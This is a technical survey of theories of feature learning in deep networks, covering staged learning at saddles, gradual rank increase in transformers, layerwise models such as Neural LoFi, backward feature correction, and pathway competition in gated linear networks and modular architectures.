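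When φ is quadratic in a unit's weights, as in attention without the softmax, the random starting values separate the units instead. For example, under the simplified equation dv/dt = v², if one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, whereas plateaus remained in the attention model. Adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus because the largest starting values were then closer together, while adding width to linear networks made little difference.

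This staged learning requires two conditions. Training must start near an invariant manifold with too few effective units to fit the data, and large random weights are almost never near one. The network must also leave each saddle along a surface that adds only a few units. Tanh networks fail the second condition. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the neurons first line up as they would in a linear network. But tanh is not homogeneous, so their weights do not stay proportional, and nothing guides the network towards a one-unit saddle. The same argument should apply to GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers.

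### Experiments on deep networks

Zhang and colleagues trained six small deep networks from weights near zero. They included linear and ReLU networks with two hidden layers, versions with a convolutional first layer, and a transformer block with linear attention. All six paused at a plateau where the first layer acted as if it had one unit, and by the end of training it acted as if it had two. These results match the theory across several architectures, but the tasks needed only two effective units, so they can't test whether networks add many units one at a time.

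In the experiments on real images, two-layer networks learned to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits. The second drop in the loss coincided with the growth of a second direction in the weights. The plateau before this drop was longer for 3 and 5 than for 0 and 1. The theory predicts this difference for the linear network, because the mode that controls the plateau has a strength of 1.38 for 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1.

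They also tested skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals can bypass the layer. Four-layer networks learned faster when the connection skipped more layers. The weights in the skipped layers can stay near zero while the others learn, so the network behaves like a shallower one. A deep network may therefore sometimes add whole layers as it learns, just as a wide network adds neurons.

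### After the first saddle

How a deep network escapes its later saddles matters more for this view than how it escapes the first, because most features appear after the first escape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies saddles at which some hidden neurons are active and the rest have zero incoming and outgoing weights. It proves that a network starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights remain small but settle into a direction, as they do at the start of training. The proof splits the network's output into a part that does not depend on the small weights and a part that scales as a power of them.

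This split suggests why later stages might resemble the two-layer theory. In a deep ReLU network with active neurons in every layer, a dormant neuron can affect the output through the active ones. Its contribution multiplies only its own incoming and outgoing weights, so its order is 2 at any depth. A path through two dormant neurons in successive layers multiplies three small weights, so it is negligible at first. The dormant neurons should therefore develop almost separately, with the active neurons supplying fixed inputs. Later plateaus could also be much shorter than the first, since the threshold for a norm of 0.01 would be 4.6 even in a network whose first threshold was 5,000. Deep linear networks are an exception because a new mode needs a new direction in every hidden layer.

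No proof covers all of these stages for a deep network. Kumar and Haupt describe such a proof as an open problem, although gradient descent did move from one of these saddles to another of the same kind in their simulations.

Neuron Pursuit is a training algorithm based on the idea that deep networks learn one unit at a time. It starts with one neuron in each hidden layer and trains this network. It then repeatedly adds a neuron, choosing its layer and starting weights, and trains the enlarged network again. The algorithm worked in its developers' experiments, which is evidence that a deep network can be built this way but doesn't show whether ordinary training builds the same network.

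### Rank increase in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved a version of the staged-learning claim for transformers with any number of layers. An attention head contains two products of weight matrices. The query–key product determines which positions in the sequence the head attends to, and the value–output product determines what information it passes on. The proof assumes that all these matrices are diagonal and that only the attention weights are trained.

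Each diagonal entry of a product of weight matrices is then the product of two weights, and it grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If the weights start at size α, one entry reaches ordinary size after a time proportional to log(1/α), while the others are still negligible. The active entries settle, the gradients change, and the next stage begins. At each stage, at most one head in one layer changes, and the rank (the number of independent directions) of one of its two products increases by at most one.

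The length of the plateaus scales with log(1/α) regardless of how many layers the transformer has, whereas in a plain stack of layers it increases steeply with depth. Skip connections cause this difference by carrying the input past heads that are still close to zero, so a head in a high layer can start learning before the heads below it do.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. No two entries can become active at the same moment, and each stage must end at a strict local minimum. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the second condition only in a toy model with one head. The theorem also excludes losses such as cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers and language models, because the weights may grow without limit under them.

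They dropped these restrictions in experiments with vision transformers and with GPT-2, a language model. They trained every layer with cross-entropy and Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and measured the change in each head's two products from their starting values. The rank of this change rose gradually and ended low compared with the rank of the initial weights. In a six-layer vision transformer, smaller starting weights made the pattern clearer. But a smooth rise averaged over many heads would look much the same whether directions appeared one at a time or several grew together. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence that training favors low-rank changes than that it proceeds in separate stages.

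### How units in different layers combine

The main difficulty for this view is that each of its units belongs to a single layer, but the computations that make deep networks useful usually span several. The car detector that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1 depends on wheel and window detectors in an earlier layer. Counting the units in each layer does not explain how the network learns to combine such detectors.

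In the exact solution for deep linear networks, the starting conditions already give each mode its own channel through the layers, and training only strengthens that channel. A linear network also cannot build complex features out of simpler ones, and doing so is the main reason for using depth.

Kumar and Haupt's result for the first plateau comes closer to an answer, since the direction w* involves the weights of all layers at once. But finding w* means solving an optimisation problem over the entire network, and the solution has no general formula. The escape time depends on w* in a simple way, but the result does not explicitly describe the feature that w* encodes and the network learns.

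Zhang and colleagues ask which layers add units when a deep network moves to a more complex solution, and they leave the question open. Different layers need not grow together. In three of their deep experiments, they gave the network two outputs because a single output would have required only one effective unit in the second hidden layer, so any second transition would have widened only the first layer.

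Attention is one case where the order is predictable. While a head's value–output product is zero, changing where the head attends does not affect the output, so its query–key product receives no gradient. In the model that Boix-Adserà and colleagues solved, the value–output product must therefore become active first. This explains how two parts of one head come to compute something together, but not how heads in different layers do.

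The scaling argument for later saddles suggests that training first makes every improvement a single neuron can provide, and only then learns neurons that are useful only together. Suppose a network needs a new wheel detector in one layer and a new car detector in the next, and neither lowers the loss without the other. Their joint contribution is a product of three small weights, so its order is 3 and its threshold at a norm of 0.01 is 99 instead of 4.6. The one-unit-at-a-time account is therefore most plausible for computations whose parts are useful as soon as they appear. When the parts are useful only together, the neurons do not develop separately, and the two-layer theory does not describe how they learn.

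Even a clear sequence of additions would not show that the network has modules, because the loss can fall in the same steps whether features are spread across many neurons or localised. Zhang and colleagues point out that features are spread across many neurons when the data cause directions to grow at different times. When the starting values cause units to grow at different times, the features are localised and easier to remove one by one.

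## The view that depth can be explained layer by layer

The two-layer theory fails for deep networks because all the layers change at once. If the layers instead learned in order from the bottom up, and the later layers had little effect on an earlier one while it was learning, each layer would face a separate two-layer problem. A theory of depth would then only have to explain how a layer learns its features from the layer below, and why those features make the next layer's problem easier.

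*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an algorithm, Neural LoFi, which replaces gradient descent with one calculation per layer. They offer it as a simplified model of training that theorists can analyse, much like AGF for two-layer networks, not as a better way to train.

### How the layers separate

Let z be the activations of the layer below, which has finished learning. Gradient descent moves the incoming weights w of a neuron in the current layer in the direction

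E[r(x) · A(x) · σ′(w·z) · z]

where r(x) is the residual, E is the average over the training examples, and A(x) is the neuron's effect on the output through all the later layers. Dandi and colleagues assume that each layer starts with much smaller weights than the layer below it, and that the output weights are the smallest of all. They also train the layers in order and freeze each one before starting the next.

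The later weights are tiny, so the later layers work close to zero, where a smooth activation function is almost a straight line. This makes A(x) nearly the same number A for every input. The network's output is also close to zero, so the residual is nearly equal to the label y. The expression therefore simplifies to A · E[y · σ′(w·z) · z], which has the same form as the gradient in a two-layer network, with z in place of the input. Neurons in the same layer do not affect one another, because they could do so only through the residual, which is now nearly y.

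The current layer's own weights are small too, so σ′(w·z) is close to σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·z). Leaving out the learning rate, the weights then change as

dw/dt ≈ A · [σ′(0)u + σ″(0)Cw], with u = E[y z] and C = E[y z zᵀ]

The vector u contains the correlation of each activation with the label. It pushes every neuron along the same line, so it cannot make them learn different features, but the matrix C can. The entry of C in row i and column j is the average of y·zᵢ·zⱼ, which measures how well the product of the two activations predicts the label.

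Multiplying by C scales each of its eigenvectors by its eigenvalue λ. The part of w along an eigenvector therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ. Since A is positive for some neurons and negative for others, a large negative eigenvalue can make weights grow as fast as a large positive one. If this continued, the layer's weights would end up mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest |λ|.

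For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal activations and the label is y = z₁z₂, neither activation correlates with the label, so u is zero. The matrix C has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it, so its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. These eigenvectors give the right features because z₁z₂ is half the difference between the squares of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. But if the label is the product of three such activations, z₁z₂z₃, both u and C are zero and the calculation finds no features.

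The supporting theorem covers only the start of each layer's training, while the layer's weights are still about their original size and the C term is much smaller than the u term. For tanh, the C term vanishes because σ″(0) is zero. Dandi and colleagues expect the preference for large eigenvalues to persist later in training but do not prove it. They also give an argument that does not need the layers to start at different scales. A random starting direction overlaps very little with any particular high-degree pattern, so averaging over the data suppresses the terms beyond u and C. This argument still relies on the main simplification, which is treating A(x) as constant.

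### From one layer to the next

Neural LoFi turns this analysis into a loop:

1. Compute u and C from the current activations and the labels.
2. Keep the direction of u and the k eigenvectors of C with the largest |λ|, and discard everything else.
3. Multiply the retained features by fixed random weights and apply the activation function. This produces a large new set of activations.
4. Repeat for the next layer. After the last one, fit the output weights by linear or logistic regression.

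The random weights in step 3 stand in for the initial weights, which early training turns into a random mixture of the selected directions.

The top eigenvector in step 2 also gives the feature that maximises |E[yφ²]| among all features φ = v·z whose weight vector v has length 1. The limit on length favours features that the layer below already represents strongly, because a weakly represented feature would need large weights. Each layer therefore learns features that are both predictive and simple given the layer below. Step 3 then changes which features are simple, and this never happens in a lazy network.

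The theory also predicts how much data is needed to learn a feature. C is estimated from n examples, with noise that shrinks roughly as √(D/n), where D is the effective number of directions still competing with the feature. The feature becomes detectable when |λ| exceeds this noise, so the number of examples required is proportional to D/λ² and quadruples when the eigenvalue is halved.

### A target with two levels

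Dandi and colleagues analyse a target built in stages. With 100 independent standard normal inputs, it works as follows:

- There are ten hidden variables, h₁ to h₁₀. Each is a random weighted sum of products of two inputs, shifted to average zero. There are 5,050 distinct products.
- A single variable g is a random weighted sum of products of two hidden variables, again shifted. There are 55 of these products.
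- The label is y = tanh(g).

g has degree four in the inputs, and 100 inputs have about 4.4 million distinct products of four. A method with fixed features must find g among all of them. For d inputs, it needs on the order of d⁴ examples just to beat guessing.

Neural LoFi first searches for the hidden variables. For this target it begins with a random lift, so that the first set of activations contains products of two inputs. The label depends on pairs of hidden variables, so it correlates with their products, typically with a strength of about 1/√10, or 0.32. The noise is about √(5050/n). Ignoring constants, the signal exceeds the noise once there are more than about 50,000 examples, and the ten leading eigenvectors of C then span the same space as the ten hidden variables. They are mixtures of h₁ to h₁₀ rather than the original variables, but this is not a problem because g is still quadratic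 in the mixtures.

The second layer's problem is now much easier, because the random lift forms products of the ten recovered features, so g is one combination of 55 terms instead of 4.4 million. The average of y times the new activations is enough to find g, and a regression on g alone fits the tanh. A two-layer network could also find the hidden variables, but it would then have to fit a complicated function of all ten without any further feature learning.

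In general, with d inputs and √d hidden variables, the first step needs on the order of d^2.5 examples, which dominates the total number required. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the test error fell, the recovered features began to match the hidden variables, and the leading eigenvalues separated from the rest at around this number of examples. The proof requires the number of hidden variables to grow more slowly than √d, so these simulations lie at the edge of what it covers. The proof also applies to Neural LoFi, not to gradient descent.

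Depth helps here because every intermediate variable is correlated with the label in a simple way, a property Dandi and colleagues call low-degree compositionality. A target composed of simple functions can still lack this property if the next useful feature shows up only in products of three or more activations.

### Tests on images

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. A fully connected version of Neural LoFi beat both linear regression and a network with random, untrained features. Dandi and colleagues report that, with the best number of features kept, its test error fell from 14.2% with 5,000 training images to 13.2% with 10,000, 12.6% with 20,000 and 12.0% with 50,000. Keeping more features did not always help, but the best number stayed the same or rose with the amount of data, as expected if weaker features need more examples to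 stand out from the noise.

Neural LoFi also matched or beat gradient descent when there were few images or few training steps. In a convolutional version, the first layer produced colour and edge filters like those that trained image networks develop. So correlations between the label and pairs of activations account for part of what networks learn early in training.

The experiments also supported the prediction about data. Dandi and colleagues computed each eigenvector from subsets of different sizes and compared it with the one from 60,000 images. The match improved sharply near the predicted number of examples. However, this tests the theory's predictions for Neural LoFi and doesn't directly show when gradient descent learns the same features.

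In one experiment, Dandi and colleagues compared the features themselves. They trained a network with four hidden layers and measured how much the leading directions in each layer overlapped with those Neural LoFi had selected. When they trained one layer at a time, the overlap rose in the layer they were training and stayed roughly constant in the layers they had finished. When they trained all the layers together, as practitioners normally do, the overlap no longer rose in this clean sequence. Neural LoFi therefore describes layer-by-layer training well, but it does not describe when each layer learns its features in ordinary training.

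### Training all the layers together

Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, sets two requirements for a model of deep feature learning. First, shallow networks must fail on the task, or the model would not explain why depth matters. Second, ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients through all the layers, must succeed without artificially making some layers learn faster than others. The derivation of Neural LoFi does not meet the second requirement.

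The model, which other researchers introduced in 2021, gives each layer its own physical scale. With two scales, the input resembles an image made of d patches with d pixels each, and the target is

f(X) = φ(θ₂(1)·φ(θ₁·x₁) + … + θ₂(d)·φ(θ₁·x_d))

where xⱼ is patch j and φ is an activation function. The first layer applies the same weights θ₁ to every patch and produces one number for each. The second layer combines these numbers using θ₂. A third scale would group patches into larger patches, and so on. With K scales, the input has d^K entries but the target has only K unknown directions of length d. For d = 64 and K = 3, that is 262,144 inputs and 192 unknown weights.

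Bruna assumes that the inputs are independent and Gaussian, that no single entry dominates any of the directions, and that K stays fixed as d grows. The activation function must be smooth and have a non-zero average slope κ over Gaussian inputs. This last condition matters most, because it lets a linear trace of every direction survive to the output:

E[f(X)X] = κ^K · θ₁⊗θ₂⊗…⊗θ_K + a correction of size about d^(−1/2)

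The symbol ⊗ denotes an array whose entries are products of one entry from each direction. A spectral method estimates this array from the data, rearranges it into a matrix and recovers the directions from the matrix's leading singular vectors. It needs on the order of d^⌈K/2⌉ examples, where ⌈K/2⌉ is K/2 rounded up.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, needs about d^(K−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Bruna's proof tracks the overlap mⱼ between each learned direction and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Early in training, each overlap grows at a rate at least proportional to the product of all the others. At a random start the overlaps are about 1/√d, or 1/8 for d = 64. With four scales, the product of the other three is about 1/512, so learning is very slow at first. The proof also requires a start in which no overlap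 is too small and all have the right sign. The probability of such a start does not shrink as d grows.

The table gives the order of the number of examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the results of Bruna's simulations with d = 64. A run succeeded if every overlap ended above 0.75. All runs started with the right signs.

| Scales K | Spectral method | SGD | Successful runs, correlation objective | Successful runs, squared error |
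|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d | d | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | d² | d² | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | d² | d³ | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The runs with K = 4 are not quite comparable with the others, because they had fewer examples relative to d^(K−1).

As the last two columns show, Bruna's theorem covers only SGD that maximises the correlation between the network's output and the target. Squared error, the usual loss for regression, adds a term that depends only on the size of the network's output. At the start of training, the gradient of this term is about d^(−1/2), whereas the useful signal is about d^(−(K−1)/2), so the signal is lost when there are more than two scales. The model therefore meets the demand about backpropagation only for a particular objective.

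Bruna proves that, under extra conditions on the activation function, the number of neurons a shallow network needs grows as a power of d, and that the power increases as the permitted error falls. This result satisfies the requirement about shallow networks.

These results support treating the layer as a unit of description, but not the idea that layers learn in order. Each layer of the target has a clear role at its own scale, but during training every layer's progress depends on the progress of all the others, much as the two weights of a mode depend on each other in a deep linear network. This coupling may be unusually strong here because the learning network has only one direction per layer. In a wide network, random later weights pass some signal back to almost every neuron, which is why the first layer in Neural LoFi can learn before the rest. Bruna points out that transformers and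 networks with skip connections do not assign each layer its own scale, so the model's division by scale may not apply to them.

### Later layers correct earlier ones

In a staircase function, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of ±1, each term adds one new variable to those in the term before. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied such functions in two-layer networks in 2022. Their work implies that learning one feature can help a network learn another even without depth. In 2023 Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee, among others, proved guarantees for three-layer networks on targets in which one learned feature becomes the input to another function. The two-level target above builds on these results. In 2026 Yunwei Ren and colleagues proved a result for convolutional networks of any depth on data with a grammar-like hierarchy. In that proof, too, the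 layers are trained one at a time.

An older result suggests what such proofs miss. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that training later layers improves the features in earlier ones. Their example is the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and a higher layer would use it to build the squared term. But a lower layer that trains alone fits as much of the whole target as it can, so its best fit might be (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly includes x₃. If training then freezes the layer, the layers above it have to build on this error. If both layers train together, the higher layer gradually fits the squared term and removes it from the residual, so the lower layer can drop x₃.

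Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens in a class of deep networks that square their activations and have skip connections. A variant of SGD learns the target with a number of examples that is polynomial in the input dimension, which no kernel method can do. In their theorem, the layers of the target contribute less and less to the output as they get higher. Suppose an earlier layer contributes with weight a, the lowest layer that has not yet trained contributes with weight b, and the network's remaining error is ε. Up to constant factors, the squared error in the earlier layer's features is then at most

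(b² + ε²)/a²

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the b² term allows a squared error of about 0.01. After the next layer trains, b might fall to 0.01. If ε falls with it, the bound drops to about 0.0001, even though the earlier layer seemed to have finished learning.

Experiments on image networks are consistent with this. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 80 epochs (passes through the data), until it stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's filters improved again. In VGG-19 and a wide ResNet, training one layer or block at a time gave lower accuracy than joint training. For moderately wide networks, layerwise training stopped helping after about three layers.

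This counts against the strict layerwise assumption, but the bound also suggests that the assumption is a good approximation when each layer contributes much less than the one before, because the corrections are then small. On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network with two hidden layers could classify more than 75% of images correctly, while going from depth seven to depth eight added less than one percentage point. Timing also matters, because Neural LoFi describes how a layer first finds its features, which happens before the corrections. Dandi and colleagues list backward feature correction among the additions that would bring their theory closer to real networks.

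### Which features belong together

Even where the layerwise picture is accurate, it does not divide a layer into parts. For each layer, Neural LoFi lists directions ranked only by how strongly each predicts the label. Suppose the label is the sum of two separate sub-tasks, y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with independent standard normal inputs. The matrix C has the eigenvalue 1 for both (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. Any mixture of these two directions is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, including (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, which combines all four inputs, so the calculation finds the right space but not its division into sub-tasks.

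If one sub-task had a larger weight than the other, the eigenvalues would differ and the eigenvectors would separate. But the list would not indicate which eigenvectors belonged together, and the random lift would mix all the retained features in every neuron of the next layer. With several outputs, the method can link features to combinations of outputs, but still cannot trace a sub-task from one layer to the next. The multiscale model avoids the problem only because each of its layers has a single feature to learn.

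## The view that modules are pathways competing during training

On this view, a deep network's output is a sum over pathways, and training determines which pathways grow. Each pathway runs from input to output, so it can connect the parts of a sub-task that lie in different layers. Pathways could therefore be the modules that an extension of AGF would need.

Kunin and colleagues cite four works as theories of modularity. Two of them use gated networks to explain how pathways grow during training. The other two analyze trained transformers: a 2025 paper on circuit tracing by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which gives the most direct example of a sum over pathways.

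### A transformer as a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues studied small language models that have attention heads but no separate layers of neurons. A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. Because of skip connections, each attention head adds its output to these vectors instead of replacing them. An unembedding matrix W_U then turns the resulting sums into scores.

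A head is a linear map once its attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from the earlier ones, is fixed. With H₁ to Hₙ for the heads and 1 for the skip connection, a model with one layer computes

scores = W_U(1 + H₁ + … + Hₙ)W_E

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path:

scores = W_U W_E + W_U H₁W_E + … + W_U HₙW_E

The term W_U W_E is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. It moves no information between positions, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms lets earlier tokens influence the prediction through one head. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where they could plausibly recur.

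A single path can still mix several behaviours. A head's attention depends on the earlier token and the current one, but what it passes on depends only on the earlier token. A head that raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

A second layer, with heads G₁ to Gₙ, multiplies the expression by another bracket:

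scores = W_U W_E + Σᵢ W_U HᵢW_E + Σⱼ W_U GⱼW_E + Σᵢⱼ W_U GⱼHᵢW_E

In the last group of terms, a second-layer head passes on information that a first-layer head has already moved. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 composed paths. A model with L layers of n heads has (1 + n)^L paths in total, or about 138 billion for ten layers of twelve heads.

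Many of these paths may contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of each path length in a two-layer model by running it repeatedly with the attention patterns held fixed. In the first run they blocked the output of every head, which left only the direct path. In each later run they inserted the head outputs saved from the previous run, which added paths through one more head. Paths through more than one head reduced the loss only slightly, although Elhage and colleagues suspect such paths matter more in larger models.

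The heads in different layers did work together, in a way that the sum of paths leaves out. Some second-layer heads were induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise that following token's score. If "Dursley" has appeared once and its first piece appears again, an induction head predicts the second piece. It needs a first-layer head that adds to each position information about the previous token. That information changes where the induction head attends, but the expansion treats attention as given. The expansion therefore describes what each path carries but not what determines which paths the model uses.

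The expansion has two further limits as a theory of modules. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their activation functions prevent them from being multiplied out into separate paths. The paths also do not train separately, because every term contains both the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U, although one can read the paths separately after training.

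### Gated deep linear networks

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, offer a theory of how such paths grow. Their gated deep linear network is a graph in which each node is a layer of neurons and each edge is a weight matrix. Nodes and edges have gates, which depend on the input and are 1 when open and 0 when closed. A node v computes

h_v = g_v · Σₑ gₑWₑh_source(e)

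where the sum covers its incoming edges. For any single input the gates are fixed and the network is linear. Different inputs open different pathways, so the network as a whole can compute nonlinear functions.

A ReLU neuron also fits this description, since its output equals step(w·x) · (w·x), where the step function is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The attention patterns in the path expansion play a similar role, because the rest of the model is linear once the input determines them.

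The XOR task, determining whether two inputs of ±1 differ, is a simple test because no linear network can solve it. Saxe and colleagues built a gated network with four pathways, each open for one of the four possible inputs. The learning curve they calculated for it closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and small starting weights.

Let g_p be the product of the gates along pathway p, and r the residual. Measured in suitable units of time, gradient flow changes the weight matrix on edge e as

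dWₑ/dt = Σ_p W_after(p)ᵀ · E[g_p r xᵀ] · W_before(p)ᵀ

The sum covers every pathway through e, and W_before and W_after are the products of the matrices before and after e on that pathway. The middle factor is the correlation between the residual and the input on the examples that open the pathway. Written out, it is

E[g_p r xᵀ] = E[g_p y xᵀ] − Σⱼ Wⱼ E[gⱼg_p x xᵀ]

where j runs over all the pathways that end at the same output. The gates appear only inside the averages, so each pathway trains like a deep linear network on its own selection of the data.

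Two pathways can therefore affect each other's training in two ways. If they are open on the same inputs, each changes the residual that the other has to fit, much as neurons do in a two-layer network. If they share a weight matrix, a change to it that benefits one pathway also alters the other. Pathways that never open together and share no weights train independently, as in the XOR network.

### Why shared weights grow faster

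The sum over pathways gives an advantage to matrices that many pathways use. Suppose a network receives an object from one of two cameras and must list the object's properties on one of two screens. The four possible routes are equally common, and the correct list for an object is the same on each. Each camera has its own first matrix and each screen has its own last matrix, but all four routes share one middle matrix.

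The equations simplify if the data correlations for all pathways have the same singular vectors and the weights start out aligned with them. Each mode then develops separately, as in the exact solution for deep linear networks. For a mode of strength 1 and inputs of variance 1, let a be its strength in each camera and screen matrix and b its strength in the middle matrix. Then

da/dt = ½ab(1 − a²b)

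db/dt = a²(1 − a²b)

The factor of ½ arises because each camera or screen is used in only half of the examples, whereas the middle matrix is used in all of them.

The same task has another solution, in which each route has its own three matrices. Only a quarter of the examples use each matrix, so its strength c obeys dc/dt = ¼c²(1 − c³). The table compares the two designs when every strength starts at 0.1.

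| Matrix | Routes that use it | Initial growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared design, middle | 4 | 0.0100 |
| Shared design, camera or screen | 2 | 0.0050 |
| Separate design, any | 1 | 0.0025 |

The shared design learns half of the mode by t ≈ 14, and the separate design by t ≈ 37. If one network contained both, the separate pathways would have learned less than 0.4% of the mode when the shared ones had learned half. The residual would then shrink before the separate pathways could grow. Saxe and colleagues call this a race between pathways and conclude that gradient descent is biased towards shared representations.

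In the shared design, b also ends up about √2 times as large as a, and for M cameras and M screens the ratio is √M. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with M = 7, even though the weights started random rather than aligned.

### When the shared solution wins

The simulated network had seven input domains and seven output domains. It trained on only four output domains for each input domain, but it performed perfectly on the untrained routes. Each object produced the same hidden representation whichever input domain it came from, and every output matrix had learned to use that representation. A network with a separate pathway for each route would have had no trained pathway for a new route.

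This depends on training enough of the routes. The middle matrix grows quickly because many routes contribute to it, so its advantage is small when few do. In simulations with ten input domains, networks reliably learned shared solutions once training included about 40% of the routes.

The starting weights must also be small. Networks with large starting weights reached zero training error but failed on new routes, because they were in the lazy regime and kept a different random representation for each input domain.

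Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They applied different transformations, such as rotations and permutations, to the inputs and outputs of standard datasets, creating 1,600 routes for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST. Again, networks trained on about 40% of the routes did nearly as well on the rest, provided the starting weights were small. These experiments relax the assumption that all the data share the same singular vectors, but the researchers still set the gates by hand.

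The advantage of sharing also depends on every route needing the same mapping. If the mappings differed, the routes would push the middle matrix in different directions, and their contributions could cancel.

The result is only partly modular. Removing one camera's matrix would disable only the routes from that camera, but removing the middle matrix would disable every route. This is a problem for applying AGF to one pathway at a time, because AGF's dormant neurons share no weights. The race favours pathways that share weights, and training one of these changes the others even when they are closed.

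### Whether modules specialise

Designers can rule out sharing by building separate modules into a network, but the modules may still fail to specialise. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using deep linear networks simple enough to solve exactly.

One of their tasks has eight objects, each with three binary features (size, shape and colour) and a unique label. The network receives both the features and the label. Some of its outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object. A specialised module would calculate the feature outputs from the feature inputs alone, which would help it generalise. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to determine that mapping 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A mapping that relies on the labels has to be learned from all eight.

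Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary dense network never finds the fully specialised solution for any dataset in the family they considered. The label and the features both help predict the feature outputs, so gradient descent uses both. Giving these outputs their own module is not enough if that module also receives the label. Only a network that perfectly separates both the inputs and the outputs learns the specialised mapping.

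The theorem rules out perfect specialisation but allows parts that do one job largely without the rest, which is all that a useful definition of a module requires. With n features and one label of size 1 per object, the formulas imply that a network trained on every object derives a share 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) of each feature output from the features, which is 8/9 for three features and more than 99.9% for ten. The label matters more when its signal is strong or repeated across several inputs.

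The interference can still be large in practice. Jarvis and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits side by side. Thirty outputs identified the digits separately, and another thousand identified the whole number. In a single network, the error on the separate digits could not settle until the error on the whole number was low. In a network with two parallel streams, one for each set of outputs, the separate-digit outputs learned without this delay, and they were the only outputs in either network that generalised well to new images. Because the researchers chose where to divide the network, the experiment shows that a good division helps but does not show that training finds one.

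### Mixed selectivity in ReLU networks

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studies what training does without built-in modules by looking for gated networks that learn in exactly the same way as a given ReLU network. Such a gated network always exists, because one can copy the on–off pattern of every ReLU neuron into the gates. But a description with as many pathways as neurons explains nothing, so the aim is to find a gated network with only a few pathways.

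Their first example adds a third input, +Δ or −Δ, to the XOR task. Its sign alone gives the correct answer, so a linear solution now exists. One candidate gated network uses this with two pathways, one for positive examples and one for negative examples. Another ignores the shortcut and has a pathway for each of the four examples. The growth rates of the two networks are proportional to

Δ/2 and √(1/8 + Δ²/16)

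When Δ = 1, these values are 0.50 for the linear solution and 0.43 for the four-pathway solution, so the linear solution learns faster. When Δ = 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.375, so the four-pathway solution learns faster. The two values are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. In simulations, a ReLU network followed whichever gated network was faster, so for small Δ it learned a nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available.

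The main task bears more directly on modularity. A network receives an item and one of three contexts and must output the item's properties. Some properties are required in every context, others in only one. A cleanly modular network might have one pathway for the common properties and one for each context.

The ReLU network instead behaved like a gated network with one pathway that was always open and three more that were each open in two of the three contexts. None of its neurons was specific to a single context. Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity, meaning that neurons respond in several contexts but fall into a few groups with consistent patterns.

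Such pathways can produce an output in one context and not in others. As a simplified example, suppose the output should be 1 in context 1 and 0 in the others, and each pathway adds a fixed amount whenever it is open.

| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Open in 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Open in 1 and 3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 |
| Open in 2 and 3 | – | −2/3 | −2/3 |
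| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The always-open pathway learns the average, and the other pathways learn corrections to it and to each other. Removing the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 would change the outputs to 2/3, −1/3 and 0, which makes them worse in two contexts.

This arrangement arises because a pathway open in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a pathway open in one, so it learns faster and outcompetes it. Reuse increased with the number of contexts. In networks with four or five contexts, each contextual pathway was open in all but one of them.

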